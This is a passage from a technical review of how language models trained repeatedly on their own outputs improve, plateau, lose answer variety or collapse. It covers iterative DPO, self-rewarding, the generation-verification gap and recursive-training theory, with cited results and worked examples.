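Zhou and colleagues instead looked for agreement within a single round, between the prompted judge and the implicit reward. At each training step, both label every pair. An extra loss term pulls their predictions together, and DPO trains only on pairs where they agree. Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate rose from 10.8% to 14.5%, 18.5% and 24.9% over three rounds. Mistral-Instruct's rose from 22.1% to 28.8%, 34.8% and 35.0%, so it barely improved in the third round but did not decline.

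If two scorers are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, the labels they agree on are right about 84% of the time. If one is guessing, the labels they agree on are only as accurate as the other scorer's. The method therefore works only if training makes both scorers better than chance. On RewardBench, the researchers found that the labels the two scorers agreed on were more accurate than either scorer's labels alone.

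The method also makes several other changes, such as a length penalty in some rounds and four versions of the judging prompt. The researchers repeated the third round from the second-round Mistral model, removing one component each time. Every version scored between 22.4% and 23.8%, well above the 18.5% at the start of the round. No single component was essential, so it is hard to credit agreement alone with preventing the stall.

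Changing the reference model may also help. In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), ordinary repeated DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 28.7% after two iterations and fell to 23.4% after the third. With an average of all earlier models as the reference, the win rate after the third iteration was 31.6%, and with learned weights for that average it was 38.8%. Like the cap in *CREAM*, an averaged reference limits how far a new round can move the model in a direction that earlier rounds did not take.

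### Written principles and the question of size

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, blames this kind of failure on model size. The experiment followed Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Zhang fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to follow instructions, then gave it questions designed to draw out harmful answers. The model answered each question, criticised its answer under a randomly chosen principle and wrote a safer version. Zhang fine-tuned it on about 10,000 of these revisions. The new model then wrote two answers to each question, GPT-4o picked the less harmful one, and Zhang trained the model with DPO on 5,000 of these pairs.

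The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%, while the MT-Bench score fell from 6.05 to 5.46. Zhang also reports "model collapse", in which some answers ended in a loop of polite closing sentences wishing the user a great day. Zhang traced this to repeated emojis in the model's revisions, which the model had learned to imitate during supervised fine-tuning.

Zhang ran only one round of DPO, so the experiment can't show a decline over repeated rounds. The looping sentences also differ from the progressive loss of rare cases that "collapse" usually describes. Still, the experiment shows how easily a small flaw in self-written data can grow. Nobody removed the emojis before the model trained on them, and GPT-4o chose answers for harmlessness, a criterion that gave little reason to reject a cheerful ending.

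Zhang concludes that self-improvement emerges only in larger models, but testing one model of one size can't establish that. Anthropic's original model, with about 52 billion parameters, differed from Zhang's in training data and method as well as size. In the *CREAM* results, Llama 3 8B held up much better over two rounds than the larger but older Llama 2 13B, which suggests that how well a model can answer and judge at the start matters more than its number of parameters.

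### Runs of five or more rounds

Llama 3 8B's performance also declined eventually. *CREAM* continued both versions of the Llama training to M6, the model after five rounds of training on self-generated data.

| Model | No penalty | Change | Penalty | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2, first round | 80.99 | +0.75 | 81.72 | +1.48 |
| M3, second | 80.71 | −0.28 | 83.37 | +1.65 |
| M4, third | 79.32 | −1.39 | 83.65 | +0.28 |
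| M5, fourth | 75.55 | −3.77 | 83.08 | −0.57 |
| M6, fifth | 68.59 | −6.96 | 82.73 | −0.35 |

Without the penalty, the decline sped up, and each of the last two losses was about two or three times the one before. All five benchmarks fell in both of those rounds, and the GSM8K score ended at 59.3%, down from 78.4% at M1. One would expect this if each model produced worse training labels for the next. With the penalty, the average peaked at M4 and then plateaued, slipping by less than a point over two rounds, while the GSM8K score was highest in the final round.

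The later rounds must have reused some prompts, because the researchers had about 21,000 in total and ranked answers to roughly 9,600 in each of the five rounds. If the unpenalised run followed the same schedule, reuse could have added to its losses, but the penalised model went through the same repetition almost unharmed. These are single runs, and most of the prompts came from the training questions of the same tests used to measure the models, so the result may not carry over to open-ended conversation.

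*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes up to six rounds of DPO on a different task, training a model to turn another model's internal activations back into text. Reconstruction improved a lot in the first few rounds and less afterwards. Different inputs still produced different outputs, but individual outputs became more repetitive with every round. The researchers therefore chose the version that did best on validation data instead of automatically using the last one.

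An LLM judge may miss this kind of damage. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), researchers tested whether traits such as blissfulness would grow stronger when models were fine-tuned in repeated cycles. With DPO, they often did. The LLM judge's scores showed only a limited loss of coherence, but by the fourth cycle the average sentence was drastically shorter and the text was repetitive. In a supervised fine-tuning run that tested a fixation on luck, the judge gave the final model nearly the highest possible score for the trait, although its answers were mostly repeated lucky emojis.

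## Loss of variety in the answers

A model's answers can grow more alike while its scores rise, because most benchmarks mark only one answer per question. Three groups sampled many answers to each question as training went on. Accuracy on a single try rose for two to six rounds and then levelled off, while variety fell. Coverage, the share of questions that a model gets right at least once in many tries, held steady when the training answers were checked against known solutions but fell when a language model judged them.

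### Higher accuracy, less variety

Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B on four kinds of task. They first fine-tuned each model on the dataset's own solutions. In every later round, the model wrote 50 answers to each training question, and an answer counted as correct if its final result matched the known solution. The researchers then trained the next model with SFT on the correct answers, DPO on pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, or the two in alternation. The table gives Mistral-7B's accuracy in the best round of each method.

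| Task | After seed SFT | SFT | DPO | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 73.38 | 77.81 | 79.85 | 79.60 |
| GSM8K | 61.79 | 68.92 | 70.96 | 72.78 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 11.56 | 15.38 | 15.26 | 17.58 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 35.2 | 35.8 | 37.0 | 36.4 |

Accuracy levelled off or slipped after four or five iterations. The fine-tuning on known solutions counts as the first of these, so the models got three or four useful rounds out of their own answers. Wu and colleagues suggest using DPO when more than half of the seed model's sampled answers are right and SFT otherwise. That rule picks the right family of method in 11 of their 12 combinations of model and task, the exception being Mistral-7B on MATH. (Some of the shares behind it look odd. Mistral-7B supposedly gets 63% of its sampled MBPP answers right, yet it scored 35% on a single try.)

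The researchers measured variety only on Mistral-7B, using distinct n-grams, embedding distance and, for mathematics, the share of distinct equations. All three measures fell over the rounds under every training method they tried, among correct and incorrect answers alike. DPO preserved slightly more embedding distance than SFT did.

*DIVE* (Qin, Liu and Liu, 2025) followed Mistral-7B through six rounds of DPO on GSM8K and MATH. It is not a fully independent check, because Pengfei Liu worked on both papers and the methods are similar. Accuracy rose by 10 to 12 points on GSM8K and 2 to 4 on MATH, usually peaking between the fourth and sixth rounds. Variety declined steadily under ordinary training, but coverage over 50 tries barely changed.

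Answers to easy questions lost the most variety. On questions the model got right at least 80% of the time, variety fell by 43.8% among correct answers and 53.4% among incorrect ones. On questions it got right less than 20% of the time, the losses were 19.7% and 25.0%. Variety also fell further when the model wrote 50 answers per question in each round instead of 10. One possible reason is that the researchers trained only on questions with both a correct and an incorrect answer. In 50 tries, the model usually makes a mistake even on an easy question, so more easy questions enter training.

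### When coverage falls too

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned four Qwen-1.5 base models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on answers the models had checked themselves. Each model answered GSM8K questions, wrote a short assessment of every answer and labelled it correct or incorrect. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the answers it had accepted and repeated the process. The gains had mostly ended after two or three rounds on GSM8K and after four on MATH.

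For the 7B model, pass@k rose from round to round with few tries but fell with many. The experiment was then repeated with two other checkers for comparison.

| Experiment | Who checked the training answers | Useful rounds | Coverage over many tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Known solutions | 3–4 | – |
| Qin and colleagues | Known solutions | 4–6 | Steady |
| Song and colleagues | The model itself | 2–3 | Fell |
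| Song and colleagues | Qwen-1.5 72B | – | Fell |
| Song and colleagues | Known solutions | – | Steady |

When training uses known solutions, a wrong answer can't become a training target. The model may settle on one way of writing out a solution, but it is still a solution. An imperfect judge will accept some wrong answers, and on certain questions it may score them above correct ones.

An invented example shows how accuracy and coverage can then move in opposite directions. A model answers an ordinary question correctly 60% of the time and a trick question 20% of the time. The judge accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones on the ordinary question, but 50% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones on the trick question. If the next model reproduces the accepted answers exactly, each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by 1.8 on the ordinary question and divides them by 1.8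 on the trick question.

| | Ordinary question | Trick question | Average, one try | Average, right at least once in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 20% | 40% | 99% |
| After first round | 73% | 12% | 43% | 96% |
| After second | 83% | 7% | 45% | 89% |
| After third | 90% | 4% | 47% | 78% |

A benchmark that marks one answer would show steady progress here. Meanwhile, the right answer to the trick question is disappearing.

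Some of the lost coverage that Song and colleagues observed may not have reflected real ability. GSM8K answers are graded only on the final number, so a model that writes many answers will sometimes reach the right one through bad reasoning. A judge that reads the working may reject these lucky answers, while a check against the known solution accepts them. If people read the working in a sample of rarely reached correct answers, they could estimate how much real ability the model lost.

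### New abilities and unfamiliar problems

Wu and colleagues tested whether an improved model could solve anything new. They collected the test questions that a later version of Mistral-7B got right and the seed model got wrong, then gave the seed model up to 64 tries at each. The seed model solved nearly all of them. They conclude that the rounds mostly taught the model to pick out correct answers it could already produce. Qin and colleagues interpret their steady coverage the same way.

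The conclusion is probably right, but this test makes it look stronger than it is. The test rules out little beyond the possibility that training made previously unsolvable questions solvable. A model that solves a question on 5% of tries has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 tries, so the test would barely register an improvement from 5% to a reliable answer, which is a large gain for anyone who asks only once. On CommonsenseQA, which offers five options per question, random guessing would almost certainly find the right one within 64 tries.

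Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on GSM8K and tested it on algebra questions from MATH to see how the training carried over to unfamiliar problems. Repeated SFT and the alternating version lowered accuracy considerably. Repeated DPO raised it, so a loss of variety doesn't always come with worse performance on new problems.

They argue that the improvement under DPO came with a loss of accuracy on hard questions. Their measure, which rose over the rounds, is the gap in accuracy between the easiest and hardest of five levels, divided by accuracy on the easiest. But this measure can rise even when the model gets better at every level. If accuracy goes from 40% to 60% on the easiest questions and from 10% to 12% on the hardest, the measure rises from 0.75 to 0.80. The rise shows that easy questions benefited more, but only the scores on hard questions can show whether the model got worse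 at them.

### The generation-verification gap

A model can improve on its own answers only if it is better at recognising a good one than at producing one. Song and colleagues call this room for improvement the generation-verification gap. They write $J(f)$ for the accuracy of model $f$, and $f[w]$ for the distribution of its answers after it has discarded the ones it judges to be wrong. The gap is the difference in accuracy:

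$$\text{gap}(f)=J(f[w])-J(f).$$

If the gap is zero, the accepted answers are no better on average than the rest, so training on them teaches the model nothing about correctness.

The formula for a single question shows why the gap can close. Suppose the model is right with probability $p$ and accepts a share $a$ of its right answers and a share $b$ of its wrong ones. Then

$$\text{gap}=\frac{p(1-p)(a-b)}{pa+(1-p)b}.$$

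On the ordinary question above, this gives 13 points at the start. The gap disappears when $a=b$, which means the judge can't tell right from wrong. It also disappears when $p$ reaches 0 or 1, because a judge has nothing to choose between if every answer is right or every answer is wrong. Loss of variety can therefore end the improvement even if the judge is excellent. (In preference training, it also brings the chosen and rejected answers closer together, as it did on Llama 3.1 8B.)

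The two-question model ends up with no gap and 50% accuracy, always right on the ordinary question and always wrong on the trick one. Song and colleagues suspect that their runs stopped for a similar reason, because the model settled on wrong answers to some questions. The steady coverage with known solutions supports this, although they didn't track individual questions from round to round.

The gap differs greatly between tasks. These are values before any self-training, in percentage points:

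| Model | Task | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 7B | GSM8K | 53.17 | 4.07 |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | GSM8K | 74.55 | 3.55 |
| Qwen-2 7B | Sudoku on a 4×4 grid | 2.09 | −0.07 |
| Qwen-2 72B | Sudoku on a 4×4 grid | 8.82 | 16.99 |
| Qwen-2 72B | Natural Questions | 41.45 | 0.28 |

Checking a finished sudoku takes much less work than solving one, but only a few of the largest models could do it. Natural Questions tests factual recall, and a model that can't recall a fact can't recognise it either, so self-training gets almost no useful signal. Llama 2 70B's score on this test also fell during self-rewarding training.

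A larger initial gap did not lead to more rounds of progress. Song and colleagues also had the 7B model judge answers without written reasoning, by comparing the probabilities of the words "Correct" and "Incorrect". This gave a gap of about 7 points instead of 4, but the gap almost disappeared after one round. This method quickly pushed accuracy on individual questions towards 0% or 100%, which removed the variation that later rounds depended on. Model size had little effect on how fast the gap closed.

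In the first round, the 7B and 14B models improved by more than their gaps allowed, because fine-tuning also taught them to format answers as the test required, which has nothing to do with judging. A model only needs to learn this once, so the first round looks unusually good and the slowdown afterwards looks steeper. The same could happen in any experiment that scores exact answers.

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, use the idea to predict the shape of the curve. They write $U_s$ for the model's uncertainty when it answers and $U_v$ for its uncertainty about the answers it selects, and treat lower uncertainty as higher ability. Both are assumed to fall at a rate that depends on the gap $G=U_s-U_v$:

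$$\frac{dU_s}{dt}=-\alpha(kG-b),\qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt}=-\beta(kG-b).$$

Here $\alpha$, $\beta$, $k$ and $b$ are constants to fit, and $\beta$ is not the DPO coefficient. Answering improves faster than judging ($\alpha>\beta$), so subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$G(t)=\left(G_0-\frac{b}{k}\right)e^{-k(\alpha-\beta)t}+\frac{b}{k}.$$

Gains shrink by a constant proportion per unit of time, and the gap can settle above zero. Sun and colleagues fitted such curves to ten epochs of self-training on several small models. For Phi-4-mini, the curves accounted for over 90% of the variation in uncertainty. The model's accuracy on its training questions rose from 30.3% to 45.1% on MATH and from 73.4% to 88.5% on GSM8K.

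The good fit is less impressive than it sounds, since an exponential with a free starting point, speed and limit would fit most curves that fall and flatten. The measure of ability is a bigger problem. $U_s$ is the average negative log-probability of answers sampled from the model, which is an estimate of their entropy, or how widely the model spreads its probability. A fall in $U_s$ is therefore a loss of variety by definition. The selected answers also look better almost automatically, because the method selects the answer with the highest log-probability per token among those that pass a quality score. Accuracy did rise here, but the theory would apply equally well to a model that settled on wrong answers.

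Sun and colleagues tried to widen the gap by replacing some selected answers with ones from DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model. On average, this raised final accuracy on MATH by 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 for Llama 3.2 3B. On GSM8K, the changes were +0.1 and −0.8. Whether they added the outside answers early or late made little difference.

### A loop that rewards its own confidence

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* studies a version of self-rewarding that has an exact solution. The model doesn't use a grading prompt. The reward for an answer is the log-probability that the current model already gives it, $r_t=\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$, and each round looks for the model that maximises

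$$\mathbb{E}[r_t]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t).$$

This is the problem behind DPO with $1/\beta$ where DPO has $\beta$, so the solution has the same form:

$$\pi_{t+1}\propto\pi_t\,e^{\beta r_t}=\pi_t^{\,1+\beta}.$$

An ideal round raises every probability to the power $1+\beta$ and rescales the results so they add up to one. Suppose a model has three possible answers to the Southampton question: invented percentages (probability 0.5), a claim that buses are the most popular (0.3), and an admission that it has no current data (0.2). With $\beta$ at 0.5, training changes these probabilities as follows.

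| | Invented percentages | Buses | No current data | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.49 |
| After first round | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 1.37 |
| After second | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 1.16 |
| After third | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.82 |
| After fourth | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| After fifth | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.15 |

The log-odds between any two answers grow by half in every round, so the order of the answers never changes. SPIN's ideal update can shrink the distance to a fixed set of human answers, but this loop has no outside target, and probability keeps concentrating until the answer that was most likely at the start has all of it.

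The paper's theorems describe how reliably real training, with a limited number of samples, reaches this end point. The difficulty depends on $\kappa_0$, the average over prompts of one divided by the probability of the starting model's favourite answer. For the Southampton question alone, it would be 2. A model that spreads its probability thinly has a large $\kappa_0$. On the hardest problems, a single round trained on $n$ samples leaves the favourite answer with a probability of at most one half on a share of prompts that is at least of order

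$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|}{n}},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could choose from. After $T$ rounds, the share of prompts on which the favourite still has a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}}+\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{T-1}}}\right).$$

In this formula, $c$ is the lowest probability that any favourite answer has in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest difference in log-probability between a favourite and its runner-up. The starting model appears only in the last term, which shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With 10,000 samples per round and $c = 0.01$, each round divides that term by about 3.3. The rest of the formula shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

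These results require the strong assumptions that the ideal solution is among the models that training can reach and that $c$ and $\gamma$ stay above zero throughout. For long answers, $c$ is tiny. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.9 at each of 100 steps, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003. With $c$ that small, the first term is nearly 200 times as large as it would be if $c$ were 1.

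The theorem for many rounds also requires $\beta$ to be no larger than about $1/\sqrt n$, which conflicts with the objective as printed. With 10,000 samples and $\beta$ at its limit of about 0.01, each round would raise probabilities to the power 1.01, and the model would hardly change. The training loss printed just below the objective places $\beta$ differently and gives the power $1+1/\beta$, or 101. The theorem makes sense only with this second version, in which a single ideal round puts almost all the probability on the answer that was already most likely.

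In either version, the paper counts a round as successful when the model becomes confident in its own favourite answer, a change Wu and colleagues would record as a loss of diversity. In the Southampton example, a model that invents percentages 98% of the time meets the theorem's definition of success. The same mathematics would describe a real improvement if the favourite had been the cautious answer. The theorems don't depend on which answer is right, so they can explain why self-rewarding models get better only with a separate reason to think that likely answers tend to be good.

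That reason often exists in mathematics, where correct answers agree and independent mistakes tend to differ, but it is weaker for open questions. Log-probability is also only a proxy for the LLM judge that Yuan and colleagues used. A judge can give its highest score to an answer that the model rarely writes, and training can then change how the model's answers rank by probability. The paper claims support from early gains followed by a plateau in Yuan and colleagues' results, but their original run had not levelled off when it stopped.

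A judge with its own preferences still produces concentration, only on different answers. If the reward $r$ stays the same and the reference model moves up every round, $T$ ideal rounds of DPO give

$$\pi_T\propto\pi_0\,e^{Tr/\beta},$$

which equals a single round with $\beta$ divided by $T$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an answer that scores 0.2 higher than another has its odds multiplied by 7.4 in one round and by about 400 in three. Small differences in score, including ones due to error, eventually decide everything. Two answers with exactly the same reward would keep their relative probabilities, but real scores are seldom exactly equal.

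### Ways to keep answers varied

Qin and colleagues designed DIVE to counter the loss of variety they had measured. It keeps the answers from every earlier round and chooses training examples from this growing pool. First it removes outliers, because choosing for variety alone had brought in poor answers and lowered accuracy. Then it adds examples one at a time, each time picking the one that makes the chosen set most varied. The table compares DIVE with ordinary training when the model writes 50 answers per question in each round. The figures come from each method's best round, and the two diversity columns cover correct answers only.

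| Task and method | Distinct n-grams | Embedding distance | Accuracy, one try | Accuracy, 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, ordinary | 0.309 | 0.106 | 71.8% | 97.5% |
| GSM8K, DIVE | 0.448 | 0.152 | 72.2% | 97.2% |
| MATH, ordinary | 0.612 | 0.228 | 18.6% | 60.6% |
| MATH, DIVE | 0.692 | 0.273 | 19.4% | 58.6% |

DIVE's answers were up to 45% more varied and about as accurate on one try. Variety also rose on measures that DIVE does not use for selection, such as the number of distinct chains of equations. Yet the model did not solve more questions in 50 tries, so a model can evidently write the same solution in more ways without finding new ones. On MATH it solved slightly fewer, but the difference was probably only ten questions, because every score there is a multiple of 0.2%, which suggests a test of 500.

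Sampling takes most of the compute. Fifty answers in each of six rounds comes to 300 per question. With ten per round, the total falls to 60, but the gain in variety among correct answers on MATH shrinks to about 3%. Reusing old answers still takes less compute than generating more new ones. On GSM8K, the growing pool kept answers more varied than a version that increased the number of new answers per question by ten each round, for a total of 210. Variety lost in early rounds was hard to recover later.

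For creative tasks, variety is part of what people want. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to invent a person with a first name, a birthplace and a job, and more than 10% of the people it invented were called Astrid. Their method, DivPO, chooses the most unusual of the high-scoring answers and rejects the most typical of the low-scoring ones, then trains on these pairs as in ordinary DPO.

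The people invented by a model trained with DivPO were up to 30% more varied than the original model's and up to 45.6% more varied than those from online DPO, which generates fresh answers at every training step. Online DPO reduced variety more than DPO on a fixed set of answers did. Online DPO works like repeated training with a very large number of very short rounds, so each loss of variety narrows the data for the next step. In a story-writing test, DivPO increased variety by 74.6% with win rates similar to those of standard methods.

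DivPO needs many candidates, and the researchers generated 100 per prompt for one of the writing tasks. It also needs a scorer that can tell unusual answers from bad ones. A loose threshold lets in weaker answers, and the strictest one reduces the method to ordinary DPO. For the invented people, the researchers added pairs of valid and invalid outputs to keep quality from falling.

Variety in the questions can matter as much as variety in the answers. *R-Diverse* (2026) builds on R-Zero, a self-play method in which one copy of a model writes mathematics problems and another trains on them. With R-Zero, the average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B fell from 49.1 after the third iteration to 42.9 after the fifth. R-Diverse penalises problems that recycle earlier ones and detects those that test the same skill in different words. With R-Diverse, the score rose in all five iterations and reached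 52.6. Gains on a broader set of tests were smaller, probably because the model wrote only mathematics problems.

Another option is to train several models and pool their output. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* divided a fixed amount of data among 1 to 16 small models and trained them repeatedly on their pooled output, without selecting the better text. One or two models did well at first and then deteriorated quickly. Sixteen models started badly, because each had only a sixteenth of the data, but improved over time. Four models had the best average performance over ten rounds. In this setup, using more models helps only if training runs for enough rounds to make up for the weaker start.

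The starting model also affects how quickly answers lose variety. *Break Step* (2026) compares models of 1 to 4 billion parameters that learn from quality-filtered samples of their own text, with each generation starting again from the base weights. When the researchers reused the same random seed throughout, StableLM-2-1.6B was among the fastest to lose variety in its wording and SmolLM2-1.7B was the slowest, although the two are almost the same size.

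## Model collapse when a model trains on unselected output

A model can lose variety even when nobody selects which of its answers to train on. In the original research on model collapse, each new model trained on the previous model's output. In theory, if that output is a fair random sample, rare cases take many generations to disappear. But small language models have got much worse within ten generations, partly because the researchers generated text in ways that favour likely words.

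### Rare cases and three kinds of error

Model collapse became widely known through a 2023 preprint, published in *Nature* a year later as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) asked what will happen once language models write much of the text on the web and later models learn from it. In their set-up, a model learns from human data and generates a dataset, the next model learns from that dataset, and so on. Each cycle is called a generation.

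Suppose one in 100 texts about getting around Southampton mentions a ferry, and each model trains on 100 texts. The chance that none of them mentions a ferry is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. A model that estimates probabilities by counting would then give ferries a probability of zero, and no later model could bring them back. If three of the texts mention ferries, the next model mentions them more often, but they can still vanish later. Shumailov and colleagues show that such a process always ends with one kind of text repeated forever. The chance that a given kind survives equals its original share, so ferries have a 99% chance of disappearing and a 1% chance of becoming the only subject left.

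Real language models don't just count, so the loss is less final than in the example. If a model's latest training data contained no mention of ferries, the model would still give them some probability, because it generalises from related words and retains information from its earlier training.

The ferries disappear because each dataset is a finite sample. Shumailov and colleagues consider this the main source of error, and it shrinks to zero as datasets grow. A secondary source is a limited model class. For example, a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks puts too much probability in the gap between them. On its own, this error happens only once, since the next model can match a bell curve exactly. The other secondary source is imperfect training, which misses the best fit even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model. The errors can also amplify each other, as when a flexible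 model memorises the noise in one sample and reproduces it in the next model's training data.

### The variance of a bell curve

A one-dimensional Gaussian, or bell curve, shows the effect of finite samples exactly. The model in generation $t$ has mean $\mu_t$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$, and generates $n$ numbers. Maximum-likelihood fitting, which picks the curve that makes those numbers most probable, sets the next mean to their average $\bar x$ and the next variance to

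$$\sigma^2_{t+1}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(x_i-\bar x)^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(x_i-\mu_t)^2-(\bar x-\mu_t)^2.$$

On average, the first term on the right is $\sigma_t^2$ and the second is $\sigma_t^2/n$. The second term arises because $\bar x$ is computed from the same numbers, so it lies closer to them than the true mean does. Each generation therefore multiplies the expected variance by $1-1/n$. With 100 numbers per generation, 37% of the variance remains on average after 100 generations.

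Statisticians usually remove this bias by dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$, which keeps the expected variance constant. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a rise of 20% followed by a fall of 20% leaves 96% of the original. The logarithm of the factor averages about $-1/n$, so the variance shrinks in most runs, while a few runs with very large variance keep the average constant. The table applies this to $n=100$, using the median to represent a typical run.

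| Variance left | Average, 100 generations | Typical run, 100 | Average, 500 | Typical run, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing by n | 37% | 13% | 0.7% | 0.004% |
| Dividing by n − 1 | 100% | 36% | 100% | 0.6% |

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* reports 10,000 simulated runs of a similar unbiased process, in which the mean is known. After 100 generations, the variance had fallen to 5% or less of its original value in about 10% of runs. After 500, it had fallen that far in over 70%. In the most extreme run, it had grown more than ten-thousandfold. A developer trains only one chain of models, so the typical run is a better guide to what will happen than the average across runs.

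### How fast collapse happens

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how long the loss takes. For a Gaussian, the number of generations before the variance becomes negligible grows roughly in proportion to $n$. For words, the answer depends on how often each one occurred in the original data. If a word occurred $\lambda$ times, the chance that it survives $k$ generations is at least

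$$1-e^{-\lambda g_k},\qquad g_1=1,\quad g_{k+1}=1-e^{-g_k}.$$

The recursion works like a family tree. Each occurrence of a word leaves one copy in the next dataset on average, but by chance about 37% leave none. The value of $g_k$ lies between $1/k$ and $3/k$, so the risk builds up slowly. These are the resulting chances of survival, and the bound matched simulations closely:

| Occurrences in original data | After 5 generations | After 10 | After 100 |
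|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | 96% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 86% |

Suresh and colleagues conclude that fairly common words and phrases would take very many generations to disappear if training is close to maximum likelihood.

Larger datasets can also stop the drift altogether, but they have to keep growing. Suppose each model estimates only the mean of a bell curve with variance 1. Each generation adds an independent error with variance $1/n_t$, where $n_t$ is the number of samples, so the variance of the total error is

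$$\frac1{n_0}+\frac1{n_1}+\cdots+\frac1{n_{T-1}}.$$

With 100 samples per generation, the sum reaches 1 after 100 generations, and the typical error is then as large as the spread of the data. The sum stays finite only if $n_t$ grows fast enough. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* proves that growth in proportion to $t^{1+s}$, for any $s$ above zero, is enough for a broad class of unbiased estimators. With $s = 0.1$, generation 100 uses about 158 times as much data as the first.

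A biased estimator needs more data because its errors add up in a constant direction from one generation to the next, while random errors partly cancel. If the bias shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, the datasets must grow faster than $t^2$, which means generation 100 needs more than 10,000 times as much data as the first. If the bias doesn't shrink with $n$, no amount of generated data prevents collapse.

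In the Gaussian case, a later model's estimate of the mean has less than a one-half chance of being more accurate than the estimate fitted to real data, however much data the model generates. Generating more samples can preserve what the first model learned but adds no new information about the world.

### Language models trained on their own text

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, split into blocks of 64 tokens. The model then generated the next 64 tokens after each original block, and these continuations became the next generation's training data. Every generation used human-written prompts.

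The researchers measured perplexity on human test text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations trained for five epochs on generated text alone, perplexity rose from 34 by 20 to 28 points. Even the top of that range, 62, is far below 115, so these models had still learned much of the task.

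In a second version, the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original data each time, and performance fell only slightly. They also trained for ten epochs instead of five, so the retained data may not be the only reason the drop was small.

Later models produced more text to which the first model assigned a very high probability, as one would expect when rare cases disappear, but also more text that the first model would almost never have produced. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. To test whether such repetition was causing the decline, the researchers penalised repeated text, and perplexity doubled compared with the original.

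The result is hard to compare with the theory because the experiment used beam search, which keeps track of several promising continuations and returns the most probable one. The theory assumes random samples, whereas beam search favours likely text in every generation. A larger dataset wouldn't correct this bias.

Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) repeated the experiment on GPT-2 and the newer SmolLM2 with six ways of generating text in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*. Each model continued a 256-token passage from a Wikipedia article for another 256 tokens. They fine-tuned the original pre-trained model afresh on each generation's output for one epoch. The table shows the change from generation 0, trained on human text, to generation 9. The diversity score is higher when a text repeats fewer of its own word sequences, and human text scores 88.8.

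| Method | GPT-2 perplexity | GPT-2 diversity | SmolLM2 perplexity | SmolLM2 diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 29.3 → 78.1 | 16.8 → 10.9 | 13.4 → 88.9 | 6.8 → 2.9 |
| Plain sampling | 29.3 → 58.6 | 94.9 → 99.8 | 13.4 → 14.8 | 90.8 → 91.6 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 29.2 → 44.6 | 87.8 → 25.1 | 13.4 → 23.7 | 83.0 → 24.4 |
| Top 50 tokens only | 29.3 → 48.4 | 84.6 → 70.2 | 13.4 → 19.0 | 82.6 → 57.4 |
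| Nucleus sampling | 29.3 → 49.0 | 92.3 → 86.7 | 13.4 → 21.8 | 87.4 → 47.4 |

Plain sampling draws each token with the probability the model gives it. The other random methods favour likely tokens. A temperature below 1 exaggerates differences in probability, and nucleus sampling discards the least likely tokens, which here make up the last 5% of probability.

With plain sampling, SmolLM2 barely deteriorated over nine generations, which fits the slow rates that theory predicts. GPT-2's perplexity doubled under the same method, so plain sampling doesn't always prevent deterioration. GPT-2's text became more varied than human writing but much less like it, and its similarity score fell from 90 to 7 out of 100. This is probably because GPT-2 gives too much probability to unlikely words, and training on its own samples reinforces those mistakes. High diversity alone therefore doesn't show that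 a model is healthy.

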